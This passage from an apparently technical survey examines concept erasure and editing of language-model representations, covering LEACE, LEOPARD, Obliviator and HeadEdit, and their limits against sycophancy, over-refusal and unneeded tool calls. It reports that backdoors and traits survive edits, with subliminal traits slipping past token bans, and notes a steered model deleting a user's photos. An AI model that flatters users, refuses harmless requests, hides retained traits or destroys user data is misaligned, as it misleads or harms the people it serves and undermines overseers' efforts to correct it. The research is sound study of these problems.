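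The guarantee also applies only to the distribution of examples used to fit the edit. Equal means in the whole dataset do not imply equal means in each part of it. For example, suppose replies in which the model gives in to the user have a mean of $+1$ on some axis when the user is an expert and $-1$ when the user is a beginner, and replies in which it holds firm show the reverse. If each group of replies has equal numbers of experts and beginners, both overall means are 0, but a linear classifier still works well for experts and for beginners separately. Ravfogel and colleagues raised this problem in 2020, noting that a linear classifier might fail to predict gender across all professions but still predict it among nurses.

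*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) later found that this kind of leakage persisted after LEACE in every encoder tested. The usual audit, which compares a probe's score with chance over the whole dataset, failed to detect it on both datasets. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses a stricter check, with a separate linear probe for each class of the main task and a nonlinear probe as well. The paper warns against treating its results as guarantees of complete removal.

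The problem can also affect a classifier's decisions. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, and the gap between men and women in how often a classifier got their profession right fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The gap rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the edited vectors. Linear guardedness over the whole dataset doesn't limit this gap, because the gap is between men and women in the same profession.

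### Two options or many

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell show that linear guardedness protects the last step of a language model when that step chooses between two options, but can fail to protect it when there are more. Earlier work had argued that guardedness protects this step because the unembedding, which turns the final vector into token scores, is linear.

They study log-linear models, which turn linear scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier reads the guarded vectors, and someone uses its answers to make a yes-or-no guess about the erased property. The two steps together amount to a single linear classifier on the same guarded vectors, and guardedness already rules out recovering the property that way. The proof covers classifiers that output one of two fixed probabilities. Guardedness against these classifiers is a stricter standard than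 the one in LEACE, and the $+3$ and $-3$ example would fail it because of the cut at 1.5.

With four options, the protection can fail. Suppose the trait-present vectors are at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the trait-absent vectors are at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, so both groups have mean $(0,0)$. A four-way classifier can easily learn which quadrant a vector is in, using one weight vector pointing into each quadrant, and the quadrant determines the trait. The four scores are linear in the vector and so are still guarded, but picking the highest score is a nonlinear step that reveals the trait.

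To test this on real data, they erased gender from BERT's vectors for biographies and trained pairs of classifiers. The first classifier sorted biographies into a few arbitrary groups, and the second guessed gender from the group alone. With four to eight groups, the second recovered gender almost perfectly. This is a worst case, because they had trained the first classifier to leak gender. Ordinary classifiers trained to tell two professions apart leaked little about gender in their predictions.

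A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so its choice could still depend on the trait even if an edit equalises the means of the final vectors. Finding out whether it does in a particular model requires experiments.

### Erasing against nonlinear classifiers

An edit stops every possible classifier only if it gives all classes the same distribution. Making the distributions more alike without making them identical does not always help. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tested a quadratic extension of LEACE, which is designed to stop classifiers that also use squares and products of coordinates. Ordinary LEACE made the erased labels harder for every kind of network to learn. The quadratic version slowed simple feedforward networks further, but ConvNeXt, a family of image networks, learned the labels more easily after it than after any other erasure method.

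Three recent methods try to match the classes' distributions completely. One of them, LEOPARD (*Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), is still a projection edit. Saillenfest and Lemberger choose how many dimensions to keep, then train the projection to minimise a distance between the classes' distributions that is zero only when the distributions are identical. Their best version first removes the difference between the class means, as LEACE does, because training alone tends to leave some of it.

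Before the edit, a neural network could identify gender from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors for biographies with 99.4% accuracy. When LEOPARD kept 150 dimensions, accuracy fell to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy at predicting the person's profession also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. LEOPARD deleted 618 dimensions, whereas deleting one would have been enough to stop linear classifiers. On GloVe word vectors, LEOPARD cut gender accuracy from 100% to 51.8% by keeping 125 of 300 dimensions, and the correlation with human judgments of word similarity fell only from 0.70 to 0.64. So a projection can hide gender in word embeddings from a nonlinear classifier with a moderate loss of other information, though hard debiasing and INLP failed to hide it.

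Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) used a different method in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Obliviator trains a series of small networks, each of which removes more of the statistical dependence between the vectors and the property. It measures dependence by searching for any smooth function of the vector that correlates with the property. When they tested the result with several nonlinear classifiers, even the most accurate one was close to chance on all three main datasets. The best earlier methods stopped 8 to 14 percentage points short.

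They also found that how much accuracy is lost on one property when another is erased depends on the model and the data. With vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, and profession labels available during erasure, removing gender only mildly reduced accuracy in predicting profession. They suggest that the loss reflects how a particular model has tied the two properties together, and not necessarily any link between them in the world. The loss grew when they skewed the sample, for instance by taking 80% of the happy tweets from writers of one dialect.

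*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) presents the most recent method, which uses a conditional autoencoder. An encoder network turns the original vector into a new one, and a decoder network has to reconstruct the original from the new vector and the value of the erased property, such as a person's gender. Because the decoder receives the gender separately, the encoder doesn't have to store it, and a penalty discourages it from doing so. The new vector has to keep everything else, or the reconstruction fails.

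The table compares results on BERT's vectors for biographies. Simai and colleagues measured the figures for Obliviator and for their own method, and the other figures come from Saillenfest and Lemberger. The classifiers differed between the two papers, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

| Edit | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
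| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |
| Guessing the most common class | 53.5% | 33.5% |

The autoencoder is guaranteed to prevent any kind of classifier from recovering the property, and to preserve everything else, if its reconstruction is perfect and the new vector is fully independent of the property. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training may not meet these conditions. On vectors from a small LLaMA model, accuracy at predicting gender was still around 63% at the setting they report.

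This method is also hard to use inside a language model, because the model's later layers were not trained on the encoder's output. The decoder can turn that output back into a usable vector, with the property set to a fixed value such as "non-toxic". Simai and colleagues did something similar to the final vectors of Qwen2.5-7B. To avoid a build-up of reconstruction errors, they kept the original vector and added only the change the decoder would make. The average toxicity of the model's text fell from 0.163 to 0.074 at a moderate edit strength. At the highest strength it fell to 0.018, but perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the unedited model, rose from 3.44 to 6.86. Because the original vector is still part of the result, anything the autoencoder failed to capture remains in the edited vector.

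### Does complete erasure have to do damage?

Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear classifier from detecting a property without damaging the vectors, unless the method uses detailed knowledge of how the data arose. They suspect that erasing a property is at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the property in encrypted form, and extracting it would require breaking the encryption.

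Information theory alone does not imply that erasing a property from a vector does much damage. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that a vector edited to contain no information about a property can retain, at most, all the information in the original vector except what it carried about that property. For a trait that is either present or absent, the unavoidable loss is therefore at most one bit.

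But the paper shows how to reach this limit only when the set of possible vectors is finite and the classes' distributions are rearrangements of one another. Even then, the edit may be an arbitrary one-to-one reshuffling of the vectors in each class. Such an edit technically preserves information but would be useless to a language model, whose later layers depend on how the vectors are arranged.

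The results from 2025 and 2026 do not refute the conjecture, because every method in the table lost some profession accuracy and the researchers tested each against a limited set of classifiers. But the conjecture is now less discouraging, because vectors from ordinary language models are probably far from the encrypted worst case, and the best method keeps 74% profession accuracy, compared with 56% for another method at about the same gender accuracy.

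Values are likely to be harder to erase than gender. All of these methods need examples labelled with the property, and labels for a disposition are less clear-cut. *MANCE* (2026) comes closer to values than the biography experiments do, because it tries to erase safety ratings of chatbot replies while keeping judgments of their helpfulness. The autoencoder's guarantee also assumes that the property is independent of everything worth preserving. Simai and colleagues point out that without this independence, perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible, although small departures from it did little harm in their simulations. The departure is probably larger for sycophancy, because it overlaps with the willingness to accept valid corrections.

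## Does an edit at the model's output change anything beneath it?

The narrowest projection edit changes only the final vector, just before the unembedding turns it into token scores. No layer processes that vector afterwards, so the edit can't change anything beneath it at that step. It can still change which token the model writes, and that token is part of the input for the next step. HeadEdit, a method from He and colleagues, shows how much such an edit can change behaviour, while work on image classifiers and on banned words shows how much can remain beneath it.

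### From an edited vector to edited scores

The edit adds a correction to the token scores, which is the difference between the scores of the edited vector $h'$ and those of the original $h$:

$$W_U h' - W_U h = -\alpha\,(W_U V)(V^\top h).$$

$V^\top h$ contains one number per edited axis, which measures how far the current vector extends along that axis. $W_U V$ is a fixed table with a row for each token and a column for each axis, and each entry is how strongly that token's score depends on that axis.

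Suppose $V$ has one axis, $\alpha = 1$, and the table has $0.5$ for "Sorry" and $-0.3$ for "No". After a user's objection, the final vector extends 4 units along the axis. The edit lowers the score of "Sorry" by 2 and raises that of "No" by 1.2, which cuts the odds of "Sorry" against "No" by a factor of about 25 ($e^{3.2}$). On another prompt, where the vector extends only 0.5 units, the same edit cuts the odds by a factor of about 1.5. A fixed penalty on the word "Sorry" would cut the odds by the same factor on both prompts.

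An edit at the model's output doesn't change how the layers below it process a given text, so a probe on those layers gives the same score as before. Their vectors differ later only if the edit has changed the text. For example, if the edit makes the reply begin with "No", the layers process it just as they would in the unedited model if somebody had typed "No" at the start of its reply.

### What HeadEdit achieves

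He et al. start from pairs of completions to the same prompt, one bad and one good. For sycophancy, the bad completion is an actual reply in which the model gave in to a user's false claim, and the good one is a correction written by another model, GPT-4.1 mini. They run the unedited model on the prompt plus each completion and condense the final vectors into one vector per completion. They then take the difference between the two vectors in each pair, subtract the average difference, and use a singular value decomposition to find up to eight axes to edit. They choose the number of axes and the strength $\alpha$ using a separate set of questions.

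Subtracting the average difference between good and bad completions reduces the influence of tone and format, which may differ in the same way on every prompt, but it can also discard part of the trait. In the tool-use task, the top eight axes contained 80% of the squared length of the average difference in Gemma, 62% in Qwen and 43% in Llama, so for Llama the researchers put the average back as one of the eight axes. Even at $\alpha = 1$, Gemma's eight axes would leave 45% of the average difference's length, so a linear probe could probably still detect the trait in the edited vector itself.

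The HeadEdit experiments covered three small chat models and three kinds of mistake: calling a tool (such as a calculator) when the model can answer without it, refusing harmless requests, and abandoning a correct answer or accepting a false one because the user insists.

| Model | Unneeded tool calls | Harmless requests answered | User's false belief resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 97.8% → 52.9% | 57.3% → 72.2% | 37.8% → 47.1% |
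| Gemma-3-4B | 32.2% → 18.8% | 63.4% → 69.5% | 25.9% → 31.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% → 68.3% | 90.8% → 93.1% | 48.2% → 51.8% |

HeadEdit raised overall accuracy in all nine combinations, and in seven it did better than all four steering methods it was compared with. It also improved performance on all three tasks with the larger Qwen3-14B.

Some of the improvement on tool use came from the models calling tools less often overall. After the edit, the share of necessary calls that Qwen made fell from 99.7% to 80.9%, and Llama's share fell from 98.3% to 86.6%. The edit for over-refusal had no similar side effect, since all three models refused unsafe requests as often as before. The sycophancy test can't show whether the models simply became stubborn, because the user is wrong in every question.

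The edit does reduce sycophancy, but only modestly. Qwen still follows the user's false belief in more than half of the cases, so the edit fails even the weakest of the four standards for removal, which requires a score of zero on the chosen measure.

The result is surprising because HeadEdit edits only the first token of each reply, and the unedited model writes the rest. In one example, Gemma correctly answers "Afghanistan" but switches to "Russia" when the user objects. With the edit, it keeps "Afghanistan" and continues coherently. Whether the model gives in seems to depend largely on how the reply opens. The kind of change also matters. When He and colleagues instead added a fixed difference-of-means vector at Qwen's last layer, also at a single position, the scores changed on every prompt, but none of the replies changed.

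### Reading a trait and controlling it

HeadEdit relies on the final vector containing information that the model fails to act on. To check this, He and colleagues trained probes to predict, before the reply begins, whether a prompt needs a tool. They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a prompt that needs a tool above one that doesn't. The probe on the full final vector scored 0.939, compared with 0.810 for the eight edited coordinates and 0.711 for eight random coordinates.

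The property can be read from even random coordinates well above chance, and more accurately as more are added. Yet editing random subspaces hardly changed behaviour, even after the researchers scaled the edits to make the overall change in scores equally large. A coordinate only needs to correlate with the property to be useful for reading it. To control the output, it must also have entries in $W_U V$ that move the competing tokens' scores apart when it changes. A random axis picks up a little of the signal, but its effects are scattered over the vocabulary.

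A model can also represent what it knows and what it does along different directions. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-70B, one direction predicts whether the model needs a tool and another predicts whether it calls one. The two directions are almost perpendicular near the output, so deleting one would barely change the other.

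Noise can also make a good probe a poor guide to controlling a trait. Suppose giving in to the user adds 1 to the first coordinate, and both coordinates contain the same random noise. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise, so its direction is $(1,-1)$. But the trait moves the vector only along $(1,0)$. In general, if two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance $\Sigma$ and their means differ by $\delta$, the best linear probe points along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, while the trait moves the vector along $\delta$.

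Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions ranging from the best probe direction to the difference of means in three models, comparing their steering effects with the side effect on unrelated text held equal. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the model's preference between true and false answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well, but a direction between them worked better. That advantage shrank or vanished when the probing and steering texts matched. In 59 of 60 cases (two concepts at ten depths in each model), the best steering direction was at least as close to the difference of means as the best probe direction was. They added directions rather than deleting them, but the same caution seems to apply to projection, so the direction that detects sycophancy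 best may be the wrong one to delete.

Results from He and colleagues also show that HeadEdit depends on the information staying in the model. HeadEdit repaired 57% of Qwen's errors when probes on the full vector and on the eight coordinates both correctly predicted whether a tool was needed, 37% when only the full-vector probe was correct, and 16% when both were wrong.

### Does preference training make the same correction?

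Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that for a choice between two next tokens, the gap DPO tries to widen is linear in the final vector:

$$\log \pi(y^+) - \log \pi(y^-) = h^\top(u_{y^+} - u_{y^-}),$$

where $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities and $u_{y^+}$ and $u_{y^-}$ are the two tokens' rows in the unembedding. The softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels. One might therefore expect DPO to do roughly what an output-space edit does.

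He et al. trained add-on weights with DPO on the same pairs and found that the resulting changes in scores were quite different from HeadEdit's. The cosine similarity between the two corrections was 0.19 for Qwen and 0.29 for Gemma, and only 7% and 12% of DPO's squared change in scores lay within the space that HeadEdit can reach. Yet the unedited model's eight coordinates, $V^\top h$, predicted 57% and 43% of the variance in DPO's changes on new prompts. The same features of a prompt therefore help predict both corrections, but DPO spreads its correction differently over the vocabulary. He et al. note that this doesn't show that DPO uses those coordinates.

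DPO worked better against sycophancy, with resistance rates of 54.3% for Qwen, 32.7% for Gemma and 62.8% for Llama. Applying the old HeadEdit correction to the DPO-trained models, without refitting it, raised the rate to 59.8% for Qwen and 40.7% for Gemma but lowered it to 59.8% for Llama. The axes found before training were evidently still usable afterwards in Qwen and Gemma, which suggests that preference training may also leave much of the underlying structure in place.

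### Why output scores cannot prove forgetting

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that no test of a model's outputs can show that information has been removed from inside it. Any model that passes such a test can be enlarged by adding the original model's hidden features beside its own and connecting them to the output with weights of zero. The enlarged model gives the same output as before on every input, so it gets the same result on every output test, including accuracy, attacks that query the model, and similarity to a retrained model. But a probe on its hidden layer can recover anything a probe could recover from the original.

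Such a model would have to be built deliberately, but the paper also gives an ordinary example. Deleting an image classifier's output for the digit 3 reduces its accuracy on 3s to zero but leaves every hidden layer unchanged. Any edit that changes only the output scores, such as HeadEdit, also leaves the hidden layers unchanged.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also analysed projection edits deeper in a network. Their edit finds the directions in which the data to forget differ most from the data to keep, relative to the natural spread of the kept data, and deletes them. Afterwards, a linear probe that tries to tell the two groups apart can explain at most this share of the variance:

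$$R^2 \le \frac{t}{1+t}, \qquad t = \pi d^2.$$

$\pi$ is the fraction of the probe's examples that come from the forgotten data, and $d$ is the gap between the group averages that remains after the edit, in units of the kept data's spread. With groups of equal size and a remaining gap of 2, the bound is 67%. If the edit shrinks the gap to 0.2, the bound is 2%, and if it closes the gap completely, the bound is zero, which is linear guardedness. The edits used in practice add a small term for numerical stability, so the bound doesn't formally cover them.

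The theorem covers only the edited layer. In a small network trained to recognise digits, the bound held at that layer in every run, but the probe's $R^2$ rose from 0.014 to 0.46 one layer later. Also, if the data to forget are just a random sample of the data to keep, the chosen directions are noise and the edit removes nothing real. If the forgotten examples don't outnumber the deleted directions, the edit even makes those examples stand out, because it moves them all to the same point. When the edit targets a value, there will therefore always be some direction to delete, even if the replies someone has labelled sycophantic don't differ from the others inside the model.

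A backdoor is a closer parallel to a hidden disposition, because it is a trained tendency that appears only in certain contexts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted backdoors in image classifiers by mislabelling 1% of the training images and marking them with a trigger. When they retrained the classifiers without 10% of these altered images, the share a defender might find, the trigger still worked 76–100% of the time, depending on its type. The projection edit cut this to 1.5–7.8% with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

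After an edit at the last layer, the features just before it still carried the trigger. One training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images brought the attack back to 97%, 100% and 76% for the three triggers. A model that had never had the backdoor stayed at 1–2% after the same step, so the step wasn't simply teaching the backdoor afresh. The middle-layer edit lasted five steps. These results come from image classifiers, so the behavior may return at a different speed in language models, but the proof doesn't depend on the kind of network.

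### Banning words instead of correcting scores

A cruder output edit bans certain tokens just before the model picks one. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) used such bans to study subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through text that never mentions it. For example, a model told to love owls writes slightly different lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists picks up the preference.

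Kim and Choi gave two small models one of 16 traits, either a love of a rare animal or an emotion. They asked the models for lists in six formats that contain no words, then banned the format's whole vocabulary, such as every digit. With digits banned, a model told to love snails wrote "Snail" repeatedly. When they banned the animal's name, it wrote "snai", and when they banned "sna", it wrote "snoo" and "snip".

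They also measured a trait vector, which is the change in the average final vector due to the trait, minus the part that similar traits share. Under the full ban, this vector was closer to its own original than to the original vector of any of the seven other traits in its group, in all 192 combinations of model, trait and format. Its direction also hardly changed under a series of narrower bans. The median lowest cosine similarity with the original was 0.977 in one model and 0.989 in the other, close to what two samples without any ban would give.

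This persistence is not very surprising, because excluding tokens can't change the vector at a given point in the text, and the instruction to love snails was in the prompt throughout. It is more informative that the trait kept appearing in the text in other ways. When Kim and Choi instead trained the preference into the weights, using short answers about a favourite animal, the model learned mainly to favour the first fragment of the animal's name. Banning that fragment removed every sign of the trait they could measure in the text. An output ban can therefore contain a narrow habit, but sycophancy can be worded in many ways, and a model would probably use wordings the ban didn't cover.

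Banning some tokens leaves the relative odds of the remaining tokens unchanged, so the model uses near-synonyms instead. HeadEdit may be less prone to this problem because it shifts the scores of whole groups of related tokens together.

Bans also reduced what a second model learned, but did not eliminate it. For one pair of traits, banning fourteen features of the number lists cut the transfer to 26% of its original size.

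### Weight edits built from the unembedding

The unembedding can also supply the direction for an edit deeper in the model. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, averaged the unembedding rows of a set of target words, such as capitals, continents and chemical elements. They then halved what the attention and MLP output matrices at every layer write along that average.

In six of eight models with instruction or preference training, the log-probability of the correct word fell by 1.94 to 2.81, making the word roughly 7 to 17 times less likely. In Pythia-410M, a small model, it fell by about 4, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for random directions matched in size. Mistral-7B responded weakly, and many of its targets weren't single tokens. OLMo-2-7B didn't respond at all, and Ruscio and Thompson could not say why.

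As a side effect, the edit raised perplexity on other text by at most 11% in the large models, but by 31–65% in Pythia. Most of this increase came from the part of the direction that lies in the unembedding's 50 strongest axes. Editing only the rest of the direction still lowered the log-probability by about 1.4, with no measurable side effect.

Unlike HeadEdit, this edit changes the vectors beneath the output. But it targets the words that express facts, and a model that is less likely to write "Paris" may still store the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Editing along a direction built from words of agreement might likewise make a model write "you're right" less often without changing its tendency to give in. At half strength the edit is also invertible, so it destroys no information in the matrices it changes.

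### When changed output is enough, and who can undo it

He and colleagues claim calibration, not removal, and calibration is enough for some purposes. If a model never flattered its user under any prompt, a surviving tendency to flatter would do the user no harm. Leaving the layers alone also has advantages. The model retains its information about flattery, and HeadEdit changed Qwen's scores on two general tests of mathematics and science by no more than 1.1 points in four of six cases. The largest loss was 5.2 points in mathematics, from the sycophancy edit.

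That defence only covers people who read the model's text while the edit is running. The company that serves the model can switch HeadEdit off at any time, and anyone who has a copy of the weights has the original model. Writing the correction into the unembedding would include it in every later copy of the weights, but further fine-tuning could still bring the tendency back, perhaps unintentionally. The edit also doesn't affect programs that read the internal vectors directly, such as a classifier trained on them.

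Ordinary users can't switch HeadEdit off, but they could bypass it by accident. For example, a user who asks for every answer to start with the same heading fixes the first token, and the unedited model writes everything after it.

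## If a direction is projected out of every layer, what can still carry the disposition?

An edit at the output leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so researchers who want to change those layers edit them directly. When they project one direction $v$ out of the residual stream wherever a block writes to it, the component along $v$ stays at zero in every layer. Any behaviour that survives must therefore depend on other components of the vectors. In the experiments so far, between about a fifth of the behaviour and all of it has survived.

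### What happened after edits at every layer

The edit stopped most of the behaviour in *From Behavior to Mechanism*. The study used 100 requests that conflict mildly with the values models usually learn in training, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. Llama-3.3-70B answered 58 of them and replied to the other 42 with a clarifying question. The direction was the difference between the two groups' mean activations at layer 40, just before the reply began. The study computed the direction from half of the requests, tested the edit on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

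After the edit, clarifying replies fell from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the requests and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. When a random direction was projected out instead, the counts were 19 and 23. Of the 44 requests that originally got a clarifying reply, 12 still got one after the edit, as did two that hadn't before. Those two may be noise, since the random edit also changed the outcome for four requests.

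Some of the questions the model still asks after the projection may be ones a good assistant should ask. A probe trained on the internal vectors of a 1-billion-parameter Llama, which wrote none of these replies, predicted which requests would lead to a question with an accuracy of 0.72, where chance is 0.5. A probe trained on the large model's own vectors reached 0.87. So the wording of the requests explains part of the behaviour, and hesitation over values explains at most the rest.

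Sycophancy was harder to change. Aamir and Bin Adil fitted a direction for giving in to objections in each of eight models, but only the directions for Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B passed their accuracy threshold. They projected out the directions for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and postponed the 14B run to stay within their budget. As a control, they also projected out the direction for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had failed the threshold.

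| Model and behaviour | Before the edit | After the edit | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, clarifying replies, first half | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 with a random direction |
| Llama-3.3-70B, clarifying replies, second half | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 with a random direction |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers lost after an objection | 17.8% | 13.0% | none in this model |
| Llama-3.1-8B, the same | 21.2% | about 22.6% | none in this model |
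| Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same | 24.0% | about 21.9% | this run was itself the control |

The 95% confidence interval for the fall in Qwen2.5-7B runs from 1.2 to 8.3 percentage points. The interval for Llama-3.1-8B rules out a fall as large as the one measured in Qwen2.5-7B. But the interval for the control runs from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 2.1, so it doesn't rule out a fall of that size. A random direction in Qwen2.5-7B itself would have been a better control. The Llama result is also less reliable because the software for editing internal vectors sent that model into repetitive loops in 13% of exchanges, equally often with and without the edit.

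The plainest null result comes from *The Pain Axis*, which tested 25 models on 100 conversations in which the user manipulates, insults or rejects the model. The edit didn't change the behavior of 24 models, but they had shown little distress for it to remove. The exception, Gemma 2 2B Instruct, began to treat hostility as a joke. It did this in 26 of 100 replies with two pain directions deleted, but in none before the edit or with a fear, negative-emotion or random direction deleted instead.

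Adding the same pain direction to neutral prompts made all 25 models express distress. A direction can therefore produce a behaviour when researchers add it at high strength, even if the model's ordinary replies don't depend on it. In the same paper, a steered Qwen model with 32 billion parameters chose to delete a user's photos in 75% of trials. Without steering, it never did so in 560 choices, even after users insulted it or denied its experience, which naturally activates the direction.

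Some dispositions do depend mostly on one direction. Aamir and Bin Adil contrast their result with earlier work on refusal, where a comparable edit removed most of the behaviour. An edit to a persona subspace, covered in the next section, had an effect between that and the null results, reducing misalignment by 36%.

### Several independent directions

A disposition may depend on more than one direction. Suppose a model gives in either to defer to an expert, which moves its vector from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$, or to comfort an upset user, which moves it to $(0,2)$. If the two reasons are equally common, the average vector for giving in is $(1,1)$, so the difference of means points halfway between the two directions.

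Deleting that direction moves $(2,0)$ to $(1,-1)$ and $(0,2)$ to $(-1,1)$. Their average is now $(0,0)$, the same as for holding firm, so the trait is linearly guarded. But both points are still 71% as far from the origin as before, and a later layer can separate them from cases where the model holds firm.

Refusal shows that this can happen in practice. Researchers first traced it to a single direction and later found several independent directions that each affect it.

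There are hints of the same thing in sycophancy. Aamir and Bin Adil computed a separate direction for each of their four kinds of objection. The cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.10 to 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.35 to 0.49 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the directions have something in common but are far from identical. Part of the difference is probably noise, since the Qwen direction for distressed users comes from only 11 cases in which the model gave in. Each direction also comes from comparing different questions, so it may partly reflect how hard the questions were.

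The missing signal doesn't seem to be in individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Aamir and Bin Adil scanned every head in all eight models, up to 1,920 in the largest. Models with a weaker signal in the residual stream mostly had fewer heads that predicted giving in, so the heads did not make up for the weak signal.

Researchers can test for independent directions by deleting each one alone and then all of them together, with random subspaces of the same size as controls. If the directions are independent, deleting the one for distress should stop the model from giving in to upset users but not from giving in to experts. Deleting the one for expertise as well should stop both behaviors. The extra directions should also be similar when researchers estimate them again from new examples. Otherwise, the larger edit may work only because it does more damage.

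### A badly estimated direction

The disposition may instead have a single direction that the researchers estimated badly. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the directions from the two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.82. By the sine rule from the section on guarantees, deleting one half's direction at layer 40 leaves 57% of the gap between the other half's averages. Some of that gap is sampling noise, because each direction comes from 50 requests in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Still, with an estimate this rough, it isn't surprising that some clarifying replies survived.

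The study also fitted a regularised direction, which uses a penalty to limit overfitting. On average, it separated the two kinds of request no better than the plain difference of means, and its two versions had a cosine similarity of only 0.29. With so few examples, the difference of means was more reliable.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, raise a problem that more data would not solve. They argue that a model's behaviour can never single out one steering vector. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the token scores respond to a small change in the internal vector. Steering adds $\alpha v$ and so changes the scores by approximately $\alpha Jv$. If $n$ is an inert vector, meaning that $Jn = 0$, then

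$$J(v+n) = Jv + Jn = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v+n$ have the same effect. Any multiple of $n$ works equally well, which gives infinitely many vectors that nobody can tell apart from the output.

This is correct for one prompt and small changes. But $J$ differs between prompts, so a vector that is inert for one prompt may matter for another. The proof requires a vector that is inert for every prompt, and it assumes without showing that one exists.

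Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including politeness, truthfulness and agreeableness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They steered each model with the difference-of-means vector, then with the same vector plus a random perpendicular one, and used existing classifiers to score the trait in the resulting text. They measured the difference between the two sets of scores in standard deviations and counted anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

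However, adding a random vector changed the token scores 85–105% as much as the original steering had in Qwen, and 54–84% as much in Llama. The text changed in ways that the trait classifiers did not measure.

Their estimate of how much of the space is inert has a similar weakness. They ran 200 prompts and found that the internal vectors varied noticeably along 57 to 139 dimensions. But 200 vectors can vary along at most 199 dimensions, so in a space of 2,048 or 4,096 dimensions, more than 90% would look unused in any model. The count also shows only where the vectors vary, while the proof is about which changes affect the output.

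Even if the perturbations had no effect at all, that would show only that the vector isn't unique, not that the trait is spread over many directions. Suppose politeness depends on exactly one direction. A random vector in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to that direction, so adding the random vector barely changes politeness. The same would happen if politeness depended on fifty directions, so the test cannot distinguish the two cases.

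They also built a second vector for each trait from the direction in which the internal vectors varied most. Its cosine similarity with the difference-of-means vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the two vectors' effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. This might mean that very different directions control the same trait. But even vectors that point partly in opposite directions would have similar effects if neither changed the trait much.

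The non-uniqueness matters more for deletion than for steering. Suppose behaviour depends only on the first coordinate of a two-dimensional vector. Steering with $(1,1)$ then works exactly as well as with $(1,0)$. But projecting out the direction of $(1,1)$ turns $(4,0)$ into $(2,-2)$, which leaves half the component that drives the behaviour. It also turns $(0,4)$ into $(-2,2)$, so a vector that had no effect on the behaviour now has one. Success at steering is therefore weak evidence that a direction is the right one to delete.

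The difference of means avoids part of this problem because researchers compute it from the internal vectors rather than from behaviour. Deleting it makes the two averages equal on the examples used, even though it may include parts that don't affect the model's behaviour. However, researchers can't tell from the difference alone which parts do affect it.

If the behaviour survives because the direction was poorly estimated, then re-estimating it from a larger and more varied set of examples and removing it alone should stop more of the behaviour. If the share of the behaviour that survives levels off as the estimate becomes stable, independent directions are the more likely explanation.

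### Overlap with other values

Models do not represent each value separately, so part of a disposition may lie along the directions of other values. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) studied this with three kinds of good: moral, grammatical and economic. They wrote 68 sentences in which moral content and grammatical errors varied independently, and another 68 in which moral content and the price of a background object varied independently.

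The correlation between moral and grammatical ratings was 0.05 for people and 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77 and one about paying for clean water at 9.29. Its price ratings correlated much more strongly with the morality of the sentence (0.73) than with actual prices.

To test whether the overlap affects behaviour, Cho and colleagues took the difference of means between 48 good and 48 bad actions and edited the model along this direction, one layer at a time. Ordinary projection ($\alpha = 1$) had no reliable effect even on moral ratings, so they used $\alpha = 2$, which reverses the component instead of deleting it. This edit lowered the correlation between Qwen's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68 in the middle layers. It also raised the correlation between Qwen's price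 ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and improved its grammar ratings. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as animal size, did not change.

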